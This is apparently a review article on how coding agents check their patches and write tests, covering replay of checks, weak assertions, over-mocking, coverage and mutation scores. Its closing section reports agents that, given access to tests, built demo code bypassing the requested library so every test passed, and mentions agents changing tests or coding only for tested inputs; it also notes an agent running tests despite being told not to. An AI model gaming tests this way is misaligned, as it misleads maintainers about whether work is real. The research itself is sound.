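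The 46% of checks that also passed on the buggy code can still be useful, since a careful developer also runs old tests to see whether a fix has broken anything else. A run is concerning when it contains no other kind of passing check. When the researchers did not intervene, 23.8% of runs ended with the agent submitting a patch after one or more comparable passes, none of which could have detected the bug. Another 72.9% contained at least one check that failed on the buggy code and passed on the candidate.

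The 23.8% could be too high because it leaves out checks that the agent ran only before its first edit, and because tests that need a newly added function don't count in the agent's favour. It could also be too low because a single discriminating check keeps a run out of the 23.8%, even if the agent changed the patch afterwards.

Knowing what kind of check passed helps predict whether the patch is right. Xu and Wu built a statistical model to predict which runs would pass the benchmark's hidden tests. It ranked a successful run above a failed one 52% of the time without information about the agent's checks, barely better than guessing, and 69% of the time with it. This association doesn't show that better checks cause better patches, since both may be easier to write for an easy bug.

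Of the 1,377 checks that failed on the buggy code and passed on the candidate, 370 (26.9%) failed on the developers' fix, so keeping them as permanent tests would rule out the solution the project adopted. Some may test for the wrong behavior, and others may depend on an incidental detail of the agent's patch. A new bug has no developers' fix to replay the checks on, so a maintainer can't identify such checks this way. The maintainer can still replay the checks on the old code to find the ones that pass there.

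### Telling the agent what the replay showed

Replaying checks on the buggy code took a median of 11 seconds per run, fast enough for the researchers to also send the results to the agent while it worked. They ran every task twice under each of three conditions. In the baseline, the agent received no messages. In the reminder condition, each new passing check triggered a message that "a passing check may cover only part of the reported issue", with advice to consider whether the check was sensitive to the reported behaviour. In the feedback condition, the agent received similar advice and was also told whether the check had passed on the buggy code.

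| Outcome | Baseline | Reminder | Replay feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run ended with only passes that could not detect the bug | 23.8% | 21.4% | 13.6% |
| Run had at least one discriminating check | 72.9% | 75.8% | 83.2% |
| Patch passed the benchmark's tests | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.8% |

Xu and Wu compared the same tasks under both conditions and estimate that the feedback cut the poorly supported endings by 7.8 percentage points relative to the reminder (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 12.9, p = 0.003). Before the experiment, they had set 10 points as the smallest effect of interest because they judged that an effect of that size would change which of an agent's patches a maintainer would accept. The estimate is below that threshold, but the interval includes it. The experiment is therefore evidence that the feedback reduces poorly supported endings, but it doesn't establish whether the reduction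 is large enough to matter.

The reminder alone reduced such endings by 3.2 points, about a third of the total improvement over the baseline. This effect is less certain because its interval includes zero.

Two smaller replications, each on the same 20 tasks, found no detectable benefit from adding replay feedback to a reminder. The first required the agent to make a plan and verify its work before submitting. Only 8.3% of its baseline runs ended with a patch supported solely by passes that could not detect the bug, compared with 18.9% for the same tasks in the main experiment. The second used a different model, GPT-5.6 Terra, whose baseline rate was 40.5%. The reminder reduced that rate by 7.5 percentage points, but with so few tasks, the result for adding replay feedback is compatible with a large effect in either direction. A reminder takes little effort to add, so a team without the equipment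 to replay checks could still try one.

None of this detectably raised the repair rate, although the agents had better evidence for their patches. The difference between feedback and reminder was 0.5 points, with an interval from −3.7 to +4.7.

### Running more tests, or none

Other experiments also suggest that an agent's own testing influences its patches less than one might expect. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 SWE-bench tasks and varied how freely they could run code. For Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2, forbidding test runs lowered the share of solved tasks by an average of 1.25 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Claude Code also used 56–62% fewer tokens, the units of text that determine a model's running cost.

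Claude Code sometimes tried to run tests despite the instruction not to. When Lin and colleagues blocked test commands for 100 of the tasks, it solved 63, compared with 67 when it could test freely. Contamination could partly explain why the difference is small, because a model that has memorized a fix gains little from testing it. The difference was similarly small for a less capable open model, but that model solved only about one task in ten, which leaves little room to see an effect.

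They also looked at tasks that an agent failed both with and without permission to run code. Among the failed runs where the agent had permission and ran a check after its first edit, at least one such check passed in 81% of Claude Code's runs and all of Codex's. About 54–66% of the two agents' runs made only one code edit, so most patches never changed in response to a test result.

In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) first compared six models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and found no clear link between writing tests and solving tasks. GPT-5.2 created new test files for 2.4% of tasks and solved 71.8%, while Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking created them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison alone can't show that writing tests is useless. The researchers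 then changed how many tests the agents wrote.

The researchers then altered the instructions for four models. They asked two to write new test files and told two not to:

| Model | Instruction | Solved before | Solved after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write test files | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write test files | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no test files | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
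| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no test files | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

None of the changes in the number of solved tasks is statistically significant. GPT-5.2's total stayed the same, but it solved 27 tasks that it had previously failed and failed 27 that it had previously solved. Chen and colleagues ran each task only once per condition, so they can't tell how much of that change is ordinary variation. They also don't claim that tests have no value. The confidence interval for Kimi K2 Thinking includes a loss of up to 6.4 percentage points. The instructions also concerned only new test files, so agents could still run the project's existing tests or try out code directly.

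The contents of these files may help explain the weak effect. In the five models that wrote enough tests to analyse, statements that print a value outnumbered assertions by about five to one. Weak assertions are also a concern in tests that agents commit to a project, but a print statement doesn't check anything. A script that only prints a wrong date will normally finish with exit status zero, so the agent has to notice the error in the output. Printing is a reasonable way to explore unfamiliar code, but a later reader can't tell whether the fix works just from seeing that the command finished.

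### Fail-to-pass as a standard for agent-written tests

The obvious remedy is to require a fail-to-pass test. Mündler, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *SWT-Bench*, introduced this requirement as a benchmark standard for model-written tests. They adapted SWE-bench by giving the model an issue and asking for tests instead of a fix. A set of tests succeeds if at least one fails on the old code and passes on the developers' fix, and none fails on that fix.

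SWT-Bench counts any error as a failure, including a crash when a test imports a missing function. Such a test can qualify as fail-to-pass if the developers' fix adds that function. Under Xu and Wu's stricter rule, the test would count as not comparable, because the crash on the old code shows only that the function was missing.

Mündler and colleagues also used generated tests to filter fixes. They had the same agent, SWE-agent, write both the fixes and the tests, and kept a fix only if all its generated tests passed after it was applied. This more than doubled the share of correct fixes, to 47.8%. A correct fix was at least about three times as likely to pass the filter as a wrong one, so passing is much stronger evidence than agents' final test runs, which have likelihood ratios near 1. But the filter also discarded 80% of the correct fixes.

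A valid fail-to-pass test can still miss part of the bug. *SWE-Doctor* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Django issue in which Chinese characters stored in a data field appeared as escape codes such as "\u4e2d" on administration pages. Two parts of the program caused this, one for editable forms and one for read-only pages. A specialised test generator wrote a test for the editable form. The agent fixed that form, saw the test pass and submitted the patch, but the read-only page still displayed the codes.

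The example comes from an experiment in which Guo and colleagues gave an agent tests from three such generators. Of 100 issues, the agent solved 74 with its own tests and 71, 71 and 73 with the specialised ones. Even on issues where the supplied test was a genuine fail-to-pass test, the agent solved between one fewer and two more. The researchers then built an agent that writes a separate test for each behaviour the issue mentions and uses a debugger to study the failures. Its solve rate on SWE-bench Pro was 8.0–8.9 percentage points higher than those of two simpler agents. They attribute the gain to both the test coverage and the debugger.

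### When the wrong operation makes the test pass

In the Django flush case, the test reached the right part of the program but still accepted a faulty patch. Riccardi reported the original bug in *flush() on self.stdout/stderr management commands doesn't work* after running a migration, which updates a database's structure. The screen displayed "Running migrations:" and then nothing until a long migration had finished. Django called flush after printing the migration's name, which should have made the name appear at once. But Django printed through a wrapper object that had inherited a flush function that does nothing, as an earlier ticket in Django's bug tracker had noted.

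The developers made the wrapper's flush function call the underlying output's flush function. Their test replaces the underlying function with a mock, a stand-in that records each call, and runs a small command that writes, flushes and writes again.

An agent running Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder model wrote the faulty patch, which added a flush to the write function instead of repairing the flush function. Gao traced the calls and found that both came from the writes, not the explicit flush. The assertion checks only that a call happened, so it could not detect this.

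Xu and Wu's scheme would give this check the strongest role, gold-aligned bug-discriminating, because it fails on the buggy code and passes on both the agent's code and the developers' fix. An agent running the Devstral model repaired the flush function properly and produced the same three results. A rule that uses only those results therefore can't distinguish the two patches. As Gao acknowledges, this doesn't refute Xu and Wu's method, which also records the command and the state of the code. A reader could discover the difference by studying that record, but not from the role alone.

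| Version | Official test | Explicit flush after clearing the mock's record | Writing to an output without a flush function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Developers' fix | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Qwen patch | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Devstral patch | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Of the two failures in the extra checks, the crash on an output without a flush function is more serious, because such outputs worked before the patch. The Qwen patch would probably have fixed the symptom Riccardi reported, since it flushes after every write and the migration's name would appear at once. The broken explicit flush would therefore matter mainly if some text had reached the underlying output without passing through the wrapper's write function.

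In the official test, Gao expected the developers' fix to trigger the mock once but recorded two calls. The extra call came when Python destroyed the wrapper, because Python closes and flushes such objects during cleanup. Gao then changed the test's command to bypass the wrapper's write function and never call flush explicitly, and the developers' fix still passed. It failed only when Gao also kept the wrapper alive so Python could not clean it up before the assertion. Even with a correct patch, the test can therefore pass without the operation it appears to check.

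A better test would clear the mock's record just before the explicit flush and inspect it right after. To write that test, someone has to work out which operation should cause the recorded event, and a pass or fail result on another version of the code doesn't show this.

### Patches that stop the tests from starting

A patch can also break the code that runs its tests. In the Django case where an agent used a name it had not imported, the crash hid whether the fix itself worked. Gao examined four patches for that issue, all of which prevented the tests from starting. To diagnose the patches, Gao restored the original function during startup and put each patch back before the tests began. Both requested tests then ran and failed for all four patches, so none had fixed the bug. This method helps only with diagnosis, because a patch could pass the tests this way and still crash at startup.

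Something similar happened in pytest, a testing tool that runs its own tests. The issue concerned the mode reported by an object that handles file output. An agent also edited a neighbouring function and deleted its return statement. Since pytest uses that function while starting up, none of the four selected tests could begin. Gao restored the return statement and left the rest of the patch in place. The requested test then failed and the three regression-only checks passed, so the missing statement had caused the crash, and the original bug, which the agent hadn't claimed to fix, was still there.

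If a new test crashes during startup on the old code and passes on the new code, a program that checks only the exit status will classify it as fail-to-pass. To rule this out, the record must show that the test reached its assertions on both versions.

Gao's cases don't show how common such faults are. The main study covers 118 repair attempts on 31 tasks, chosen for their relevance to these problems, and uses two fairly small models. In several other cases, the projects' existing tests already caught the faulty patches, so tracing helped explain the failure but wasn't needed to detect it.

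### Trying the tests on many patches

Running a test on only the developers' fix doesn't show whether it would pass or fail on other solutions. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 82,579 patches that coding agents had written for 619 tasks. They reran the official tests and labelled 27,749 patches correct and 54,830 wrong. Then they asked 12 agent configurations to write tests for each issue and ran those tests on the buggy code, the developers' fix and all the agent patches for that issue.

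| Model writing the tests | Valid fail-to-pass on the developers' fix | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | No errors on a task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.3% | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.1% | 80.2% | 40.6% | 6.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was the best at rejecting wrong patches but accepted only half of the correct ones. Rejecting wrong patches is easy on its own, since a test that fails on everything rejects them all. The last column counts tasks on which the tests reproduced the bug, rejected every wrong patch and accepted every correct one. This standard is severe because tasks have 133 patches on average and a single error means failure.

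In the two middle columns, GPT-5.6 Sol's tests accepted 50.2% of the correct patches and at most 11.4% of the wrong ones, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of at least 4.4 in favor of the patch being correct. A rejection is weaker evidence. It multiplies the odds that a patch is wrong by only about 1.8, or somewhat more, because these tests also reject about half of the correct patches. Both figures are rough because they combine averages across tasks. Still, 4.4 is far above the ratios near 1 for agents that submit a patch after passing their own tests. One likely reason is that these patches had not been adjusted to pass these particular tests.

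A generated test can disagree with the official labels without being mistaken, because the issue may not specify the behaviour being tested. In Caddy, a web server, a setting for default network addresses failed when a user supplied more than one. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a valid fail-to-pass test for the issue. The test ignored the order of the addresses, which the official tests check, and so accepted a patch labelled wrong. It also required an error when the setting was empty, and so rejected a patch labelled correct. The issue specified neither behaviour. On this task the test rejected 66.2% of the wrong patches and accepted 49.1% of the correct ones.

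Lu and colleagues screened the official tests with a language model and manual review, which reduces such problems but does not eliminate them. They also excluded tasks on which a range of agents consistently produced valid fail-to-pass tests, so the scores apply to difficult issues and would probably be higher on ordinary ones.

The patch collection was also useful for training. Lu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on examples of agents writing tests, selected in two ways from the same pool. When they selected examples by how well the tests separated correct patches from wrong ones, the resulting model accepted 50.3% of correct patches and rejected 64.4% of wrong ones. The figures were 44.0% and 59.0% when they selected examples only by the fail-to-pass standard.

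## The tests agents commit: 33,596 pull requests examined

The checks an agent runs while fixing a bug often disappear when its session ends, but the tests it commits stay in the project, and CI can run them on every later change. Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, examined the test files in 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents wrote for 2,807 GitHub projects. About four in five changes to test files added no assertion or only a weak one, so a reviewer who assumes that new test files check the new code may be wrong.

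### What the assertions check

The researchers' program searched the lines that agents added to test files for the assertion patterns of common testing tools. If an agent had changed the same file in several commits, the program combined the changes. This gave 86,156 test-file patches, one for each test file in each pull request, and the program sorted them into eight categories. The examples below are invented.

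| Category | Strength | What the added lines check | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | Weak | Nothing | Calculate the shipping fee and stop |
| W2 | Weak | Only that something exists | The fee is not empty |
| W3 | Weak | Only that something is true or false | The order is marked as valid |
| W4 | Weak | Only that the program called a mock | The program called the email service |
| W5 | Weak | Only that output matches a stored copy | The invoice looks as it did last time |
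| S1 | Strong | A value | The fee is 0 euros |
| S2 | Strong | An error, a type or the presence of an item | A negative total raises an error |
| S3 | Strong | Two or more of the strong kinds | The fee is 0 and a negative total raises an error |

The weak categories made up 80.2% of the patches. S1 accounted for 11.3% and S3 for 5.7%. Counting W4 and W5 as strong would lower the weak share by less than one percentage point, so nearly all the weak patches fell into the first three weak categories.

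The main limit of this method is that it covers only added lines. If an agent adds a function's new argument to a call in an old test, the patch counts as W1 even if the test compares the result with an exact value, because that comparison was already there. Banik and colleagues therefore also report new files separately, since a patch that creates a file contains all of it. The share of new files with strong assertions ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code. Codex wrote 65% of the pull requests, so its tests strongly affect the 80.2% figure. The data end in July 2025, and later versions of these agents may write different tests.

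Patterns can be misleading in new files too. On a sample of 384 patches, the program chose the same category as the human reviewers 86.7% of the time. But even a correctly classified assertion may be better or worse than its category implies. A test that only requires "is_valid(order)" to be true counts as weak even if that function checks the order thoroughly, and a comparison with the wrong expected value counts as strong.

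Before adjustment, pull requests with better assertions had a lower merge rate. Maintainers merged 59.7% of those with at least one S3 file, compared with 72.6% of those with only weak files. The S3 group also contained 4.2 times as much added code and went to more popular projects, where reviewers commented more. But among Claude Code's pull requests, maintainers merged 62% of the S3 group and 52% of the weak group. After adjusting for agent, size, popularity, type of task and programming language, Banik and colleagues found that the odds of merging were 1.28 times as high for the S3 group, which would raise a 60% chance of merging to about 66%. The developer's experience, which the data don't include, might explain some of the remaining difference.

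### The same question with a human baseline

Banik and colleagues had no human-written tests for comparison, so the 80.2% figure doesn't establish whether agents test worse than people. Two later studies included human-written tests.

*Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026) classified the assertions in Python test files and found that weak ones were only slightly more common in agents' files. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) studied 114,134 merged pull requests from 391 Java projects. Those that showed traces of a coding agent had fewer new tests without any check than the others did.

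| Study | What it counted | What it counted as weak | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banik and colleagues | Changes to a test file | No assertion, or only kinds W2–W5 | 80.2% | Not measured |
| Jhanglani and colleagues | Assertions | Mainly checks of existence, type or a plain true-or-false value | 14.63% | 11.92% |
| Milanese and colleagues | New tests | No check of any kind | 6.4% | 10.6% |

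These figures differ so much mainly because the studies counted different things. Suppose an agent makes small edits to nine old test files without touching their assertions, then creates a tenth file with ten tests that each compare a value. By the first method, 90% of its work is weak, and by the other two, none of it is. A new test that only asserts that the fee is not empty would be weak in the first two studies, but Milanese and colleagues would count it as having a check.

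The small gap that Jhanglani and colleagues found is not reliable evidence in either direction. Pytest, a popular Python testing tool, lets programmers write assertions with the bare word "assert", which the researchers' program classified as "unknown". The program found assertions in only 1,730 of the 24,941 human files, and the researchers acknowledge that this undermines the direct comparison. They also found that agents' tests more often used edge cases such as zero, an empty list or a missing value. These inputs are useful, but a test that barely checks the result can still miss a fault.

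Milanese and colleagues made the most careful comparison because they compared agent and human pull requests within the same project. When they pooled all projects, agents changed test code in 60.1% of pull requests and humans in 59.4%. In a typical project, though, for changes of equal size, agents did so in 55.0% and humans in 45.8%. The pooled rates were closer because agents had done more of their work in projects where pull requests change tests less often.

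The agent-supported and human tests looked much alike. Among new tests of the same length with at least one assertion, those from agent-supported pull requests averaged 2.39 assertions and the human ones 2.36. The difference in how many tests had no assertions may be partly an artefact, because the researchers looked only inside the test itself, and human developers more often moved code into shared helper functions, which may contain some of the missing assertions. The study also covers only merged pull requests, which reviewers may have improved or selected.

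Agents did worse in pull requests that changed only tests, where their tests ran 44.5% of the lines in the classes they touched, compared with 55.6% for human tests. Only 11 projects had such pull requests from both groups, so this result needs confirming. Overall, the evidence doesn't support the idea that agents' tests contain fewer assertions than human tests in the same project. It provides much less information about whether the assertions are right.

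### Expected values that come from the code

To write an exact assertion, an agent needs an expected value. It should work this out from the requirement, but it can also run the program and copy the output. Suppose an agent tests the online shop that wrongly charged shipping on an order of exactly 50 euros. If it runs the old code, sees a fee of 5 euros and asserts that the fee is 5, the assertion is strong by Banik and colleagues' definition, but the test will pass with the bug and fail once someone fixes it.

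Snapshot tests (category W5) copy their expected output from the program by design. The first run stores it, and later runs compare new output with it. This is a sensible way to notice accidental changes in a program that already works, but it gives no evidence that the stored output was right.

Language models are prone to this mistake when the code they are testing is buggy. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) compared tests that models wrote from buggy code with tests they wrote from the fixed version. Only 2.98% of the tests written from buggy code exposed the bug by failing on that code and passing on the fix. Many more did the opposite, passing on the buggy code and failing on the fix.

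Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much the order of work matters. They had five models write solutions to short Python problems and kept faulty ones that still passed at least half of the reference tests. For each problem they chose the solution whose fault was hardest to find. Then they asked the models for tests in two ways:

- In the agentic workflow, the model saw the task, the faulty solution as its own earlier answer, and then a request for tests, all in one conversation.
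- In the test-driven workflow, a fresh conversation contained only the task description.

The tests detected about 14% of the faults in the agentic workflow and 25% in the test-driven one. A test detected a fault if it failed on the faulty solution and passed on a correct one. All five models did better without the code.

Further experiments suggest that the models relied heavily on the code when it was available. Adding the task description to the code improved detection by an average of only 1.9 percentage points. Asking the models to reason step by step or check their own tests did not make up for the harm. When Claude Haiku 4.5 checked its own tests, it ended up with 7,789 tests, compared with 4,374 from the description alone, but they caught fewer faults. Coverage did not reveal the problem, since the tests ran roughly 95–99% of the lines in both workflows.

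The problems were short and the models fairly small, so the percentages may not carry over to a large project with a stronger agent. But the agentic workflow is closer to how people normally use a coding agent, and a separate conversation for the tests takes little effort to try. It is only a partial remedy, because the better workflow still missed three-quarters of these faults.

### Stand-ins for the code under test

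A test can have the right expected value and still bypass the code it should check. Programmers often replace part of a program with a stand-in, called a mock, during a test. A checkout test, for example, can mock the payment service to avoid charging a real credit card. But if the test also replaces the shipping function with a mock that always returns zero, then asserts that a 50-euro order costs 50 euros in total, it will pass whatever the real shipping function does.

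Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, looked for mocks in more than 1.2 million commits from 2025, in 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added a mock, compared with 26% of the rest. They identified mocks by searching the test code for new names that contained words such as "mock", "stub" or "fake". In a manual check of 100 commits, 94 of the detections were correct.

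Agents' commits add mocks more often, but this doesn't show that the mocks were unnecessary. A program that finds mocks by searching for names can't distinguish a mock of a payment service from a mock of the function under test. The comparison also counts whole commits, and a commit that adds many tests has more chances to include a mock than one that adds a single test.

Milanese and colleagues compared individual Java tests of equal length within the same project and detected no difference in how often the two groups created mocks. Their estimate was imprecise, they left out mocks that several tests share, and the two studies cover different languages, so the results don't necessarily conflict. A reviewer has to see what a particular mock replaces to judge it.

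### A function with full coverage and weak tests

A small example shows how far apart coverage and mutation score can be for the same tests. Suppose the shop gives loyal customers a discount of 2% for each year of membership, up to 10%:

```python
def loyalty_discount(total, years):
    percent = 2 * years
    if percent > 10:
        percent = 10
    return total * percent / 100
```

An agent writes two tests for a 100-euro order. The first uses someone who has been a customer for two years and asserts that the discount is not empty. The second uses someone who has been a customer for eight years and asserts that the discount is less than 100 euros. Together the tests run every line and take both branches of the `if`, so line coverage and branch coverage are both 100%.

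A mutation tool changes the function in six ways, one at a time. The middle column shows the results when the agent keeps the same two customers but asserts their exact discounts, 4 and 10 euros. For the last column, the agent adds a third test, which asserts that a customer of four years gets 8 euros off.

| Change to the function | Loose assertions | Exact assertions | Exact assertions and third test |
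|---|---|---|---|
| `2 * years` becomes `2 + years` | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| `percent > 10` becomes `percent < 10` | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| `percent = 10` becomes `percent = 11` | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| `total * percent` becomes `total / percent` | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| `/ 100` becomes `* 100` | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| `percent > 10` becomes `percent >= 10` | Missed | Missed | Missed |
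| Mutation score, leaving out the last change | 20% | 80% | 100% |

Most of the improvement comes from better assertions on the same inputs. The first mutant survives even those, because two times two and two plus two are both four for one customer, and the cap hides the difference for the customer of eight years. Coverage stays at 100% throughout, so it doesn't reflect any of these improvements.

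No test can catch the last mutant, because it behaves differently only when the percentage is exactly 10, and then it sets the percentage to 10, which changes nothing. Testers call this an equivalent mutant and leave it out of the score, since counting it would make a perfect set of tests appear to have gaps. It is easy to recognise in a function this short, but no program can identify every equivalent mutant, so someone may have to study the surviving mutants one by one.

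A perfect score doesn't guarantee that the function is right, either. Suppose the shop had meant a maximum discount of 10 euros, but the agent read this as 10%. On an order of 100 euros the two rules give the same answer, so all three tests are correct and pass. But a customer of eight years who spends 300 euros gets 30 euros off instead of 10.

### What coverage and mutation score predict

A good set of tests finds real faults. In *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) point out that people usually can't know which faults a program contains. Researchers therefore often use mutants instead of real faults.

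*Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) compared test suites' coverage with the share of mutants they caught. Across suites of all sizes, the correlation was moderate to high. But larger suites tend to have higher coverage and catch more mutants. Among suites with the same number of tests, the correlation was typically only low to moderate. According to Never Work in Theory's 2021 review of the paper, the number of tests has most of the predictive value.

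Other researchers objected to that reading. *Should We Use Mutation Score Instead of Coverage* (2015), a reply by a specialist in mutation testing, stressed that coverage on its own was strongly related to mutation score, and that this relation weakened only among test sets of equal size. *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014), from the same conference as the original paper, noted that developers seldom choose between test sets and usually want to know how good their existing one is. Across many open-source projects, the share of statements the tests ran was the best predictor of how many mutants they caught, ahead of more elaborate kinds of coverage.

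Both findings can hold because they concern different questions. Low coverage is more informative to a maintainer than high coverage, because a test can't expose a fault in a line it never runs. High coverage becomes less trustworthy once it is a target, because an agent can reach it with tests that call the code but assert nothing.

All of this work measured success with mutants, and it predates coding agents. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, tested statement coverage, branch coverage and mutation score on 6,066 faulty programs written by five language models. They had models write a large pool of tests, then repeatedly drew smaller sets that matched the pool on one of these measures. For each set, they checked whether any input made the faulty program's answer differ from the correct one, which they call triggering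 the fault, and whether an assertion then rejected the faulty answer.

| Sets of tests chosen to maximise | Faults triggered |
|---|---|
| Statement coverage | 32.9% |
| Branch coverage | 38.9% |
| Mutation score | 32.2% |

The tests detected only about 1–2% of the faults, whichever measure was used. They often ran the program on an input that produced a wrong answer and still passed. When the researchers hid the faulty code from a model and had it write new assertions from the task description, the detection rate rose by about 6.6 percentage points on average.

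The rates are very low partly because the researchers chose faults that are hard to find. They discarded any fault that at least a quarter of the available tests could trigger, then kept only the hardest one per task for each model. Most of the faults they collected were much easier to find. The comparison between measures is more useful than the rates, and it gives little reason to prefer mutation score for this kind of code. Hamidi and colleagues question whether mutation score is worth the extra effort.

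Mutation testing can take a long time. A project with a 10-minute test run and 1,000 mutants would need about a week on one machine to run every test on every mutant. Tools save time by running only the tests that reach the changed line. Google creates mutants only for the lines a developer has just changed and shows a few of the survivors during code review. This doesn't produce an overall score, but it gives reviewers specific questions they can answer, such as whether a test should distinguish "more than 10" from "10 or more".

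A mutation score also depends on the choice of mutants, so it means little without a description of them. In *SWE-Mutation* (2026), tests from seven models caught an average of 71.04% of conventional mutants, but only 39.81% of more complex ones created by an AI agent. Earlier, SWE-ABS used elaborate mutants to find many gaps in SWE-bench's tests and strengthen them.

### Writing all the tests from a specification

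A coding agent that builds a new program has no existing tests to rely on. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents can write a complete test suite from a description. The researchers prepared a detailed specification, typically about 5,600 words long, for each of 165 open-source command-line programs. The agents saw the specification but not the program or its code, so they couldn't copy expected values from a faulty implementation.

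The researchers ran each agent's tests on the original program and removed those that failed there. They then ran the remaining tests on an average of 74 mutants of the program, each of which broke a single requirement. The benchmark's own reference tests catch every mutant, so a score of 100% is possible. In a separate task, the same models built the program from the specification, and the researchers ran the reference tests on the result.

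| Model | Tests that pass on the original program | Mutants caught | Reference tests its own program passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1% | 55.5% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 50.1% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.9% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4% | 37.7% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.1% | 28.6% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.1% | 19.3% | 65.4% |

The stronger models evidently understood the specifications, because nearly all their tests were valid and their programs mostly worked, but even the best set of tests missed almost half of the mutants. Uncertainty about the specification doesn't explain the misses. When GPT-5.6 Sol could also run the original program, 98.4% of its tests were valid, but they caught only 38.1% of the mutants, compared with 37.7% without the program.

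Some mutants survived because no test used the right combination of inputs. The code-search tool ast-grep accepts several files in one command, and one mutant ignored the second file. Claude Opus 5 tested the command with two files and caught the mutant, while GPT-5.6 Sol used only one and missed it. Sol's test suites were also about a fifth the size of the reference suites.

Other mutants survived because the assertions were weak. Ast-grep can generate a command-completion script for a chosen shell. One mutant made it generate a Zsh script when the user asked for an Elvish one. Claude Opus 5's test requested an Elvish script but checked only that the result was long and mentioned certain commands, which was also true of the Zsh script.

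Using several models helped only a little. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash together caught 59% of the mutants, compared with 54% for Opus alone, counted the same way. More reasoning made a larger difference. Sol's score rose from 31.3% at its low setting to 46.5% at its highest, at about five times the cost.

These mutants are probably harder to catch than many ordinary bugs. The researchers designed each one to break a single requirement and leave everything else intact, and 73% of them fail exactly one reference test each. But real projects seldom have such detailed specifications. For 30 programs with extensive developer documentation, Sol caught 25.5% of the mutants when it worked from the researchers' specification and 4.0% when it worked from the documentation.

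The scores also give a rough estimate of how strongly a pass suggests that a program is correct. With the invalid tests removed, the original program always passes, and a mutant passes Claude Opus 5's tests about 44.5% of the time, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.2 in favour of the program being correct. For GPT-5.6 Luna's tests, the ratio is about 1.2. However, the researchers could remove the invalid tests only because they already had a working program. A team building something new has to work out whether each failure is due to a fault in the program or in the test.

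## When the agent can see or change the tests

A test can be weak because its author forgot an input or wrote a loose assertion. A good test can also lose its value as evidence when an agent works towards passing it, because wrong code then passes more often.

Suppose again that 600 of an agent's 1,000 patches are correct, and that a test passes 95% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. If the agent never sees the test, about 83% of the passing patches are correct. Now suppose the agent can run the test and reworks the 310 failing patches until they pass. Half of the 280 wrong ones become correct, and the other half stay wrong in ways the test doesn't detect. All 1,000 patches now pass, and 740 of them are correct. The share of correct patches has risen from 60% to 74%, but the likelihood ratio has fallen to 1 because correct and wrong patches pass equally often. If the agent can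 also change the test, or write code that works only for the tested inputs, it can make all the patches pass without correcting any of them.

### A library that the tests never used

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked agents to rebuild a data table whose rows users can sort and select. The original works with React, a toolkit for building web pages, and the agents had to recreate it for Angular, another such toolkit. The instructions asked for a library of reusable building blocks that other programmers could use in their own applications, rather than a single demonstration. The original program served as the specification, so the agents could check it whenever they were unsure how something should behave.

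The researchers wrote 222 tests, each comparing one behaviour of the new table with the original. A table does nothing until an application displays it, so the tests operate a small demo application that is supposed to use the library. GitHub's Copilot CLI agent did the task under three conditions, three times with each of two models per condition. In two of the conditions, the agent could run the tests while it worked and see each test's name and whether it passed, but not the test's code.

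| Condition | Claude Opus 4.7, tests passed | GPT-5.5, tests passed | Runs that bypassed the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access to the tests | 177, 165, 189 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 6 |
| Access, with a warning that the tests are an aid and not the goal | 222, 222, 222 | 221, 222, 161 | 2 of 6 |
| Access, without the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 222, 221, 221 | 5 of 6 |

The agent that scored 161 had access to the tests but never ran them. The other 11 runs with access scored 221 or 222. Ma and colleagues inspected how each program handled selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. In seven of the 11 runs, the demo application used its own code for at least one of these features, and the library's version was either unused or missing. One agent delivered no library, only a demo in a single 1,758-line file.

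To confirm that the library code was unused, the researchers disabled it and ran the tests again. One GPT-5.5 program passed all 29 resizing tests with or without its library's resizing code. In a Claude program whose demo did use the library, disabling that code made 12 of the 29 tests fail. This is a form of mutation testing in which the change is the removal of a whole component, and a maintainer can do it without writing new tests.

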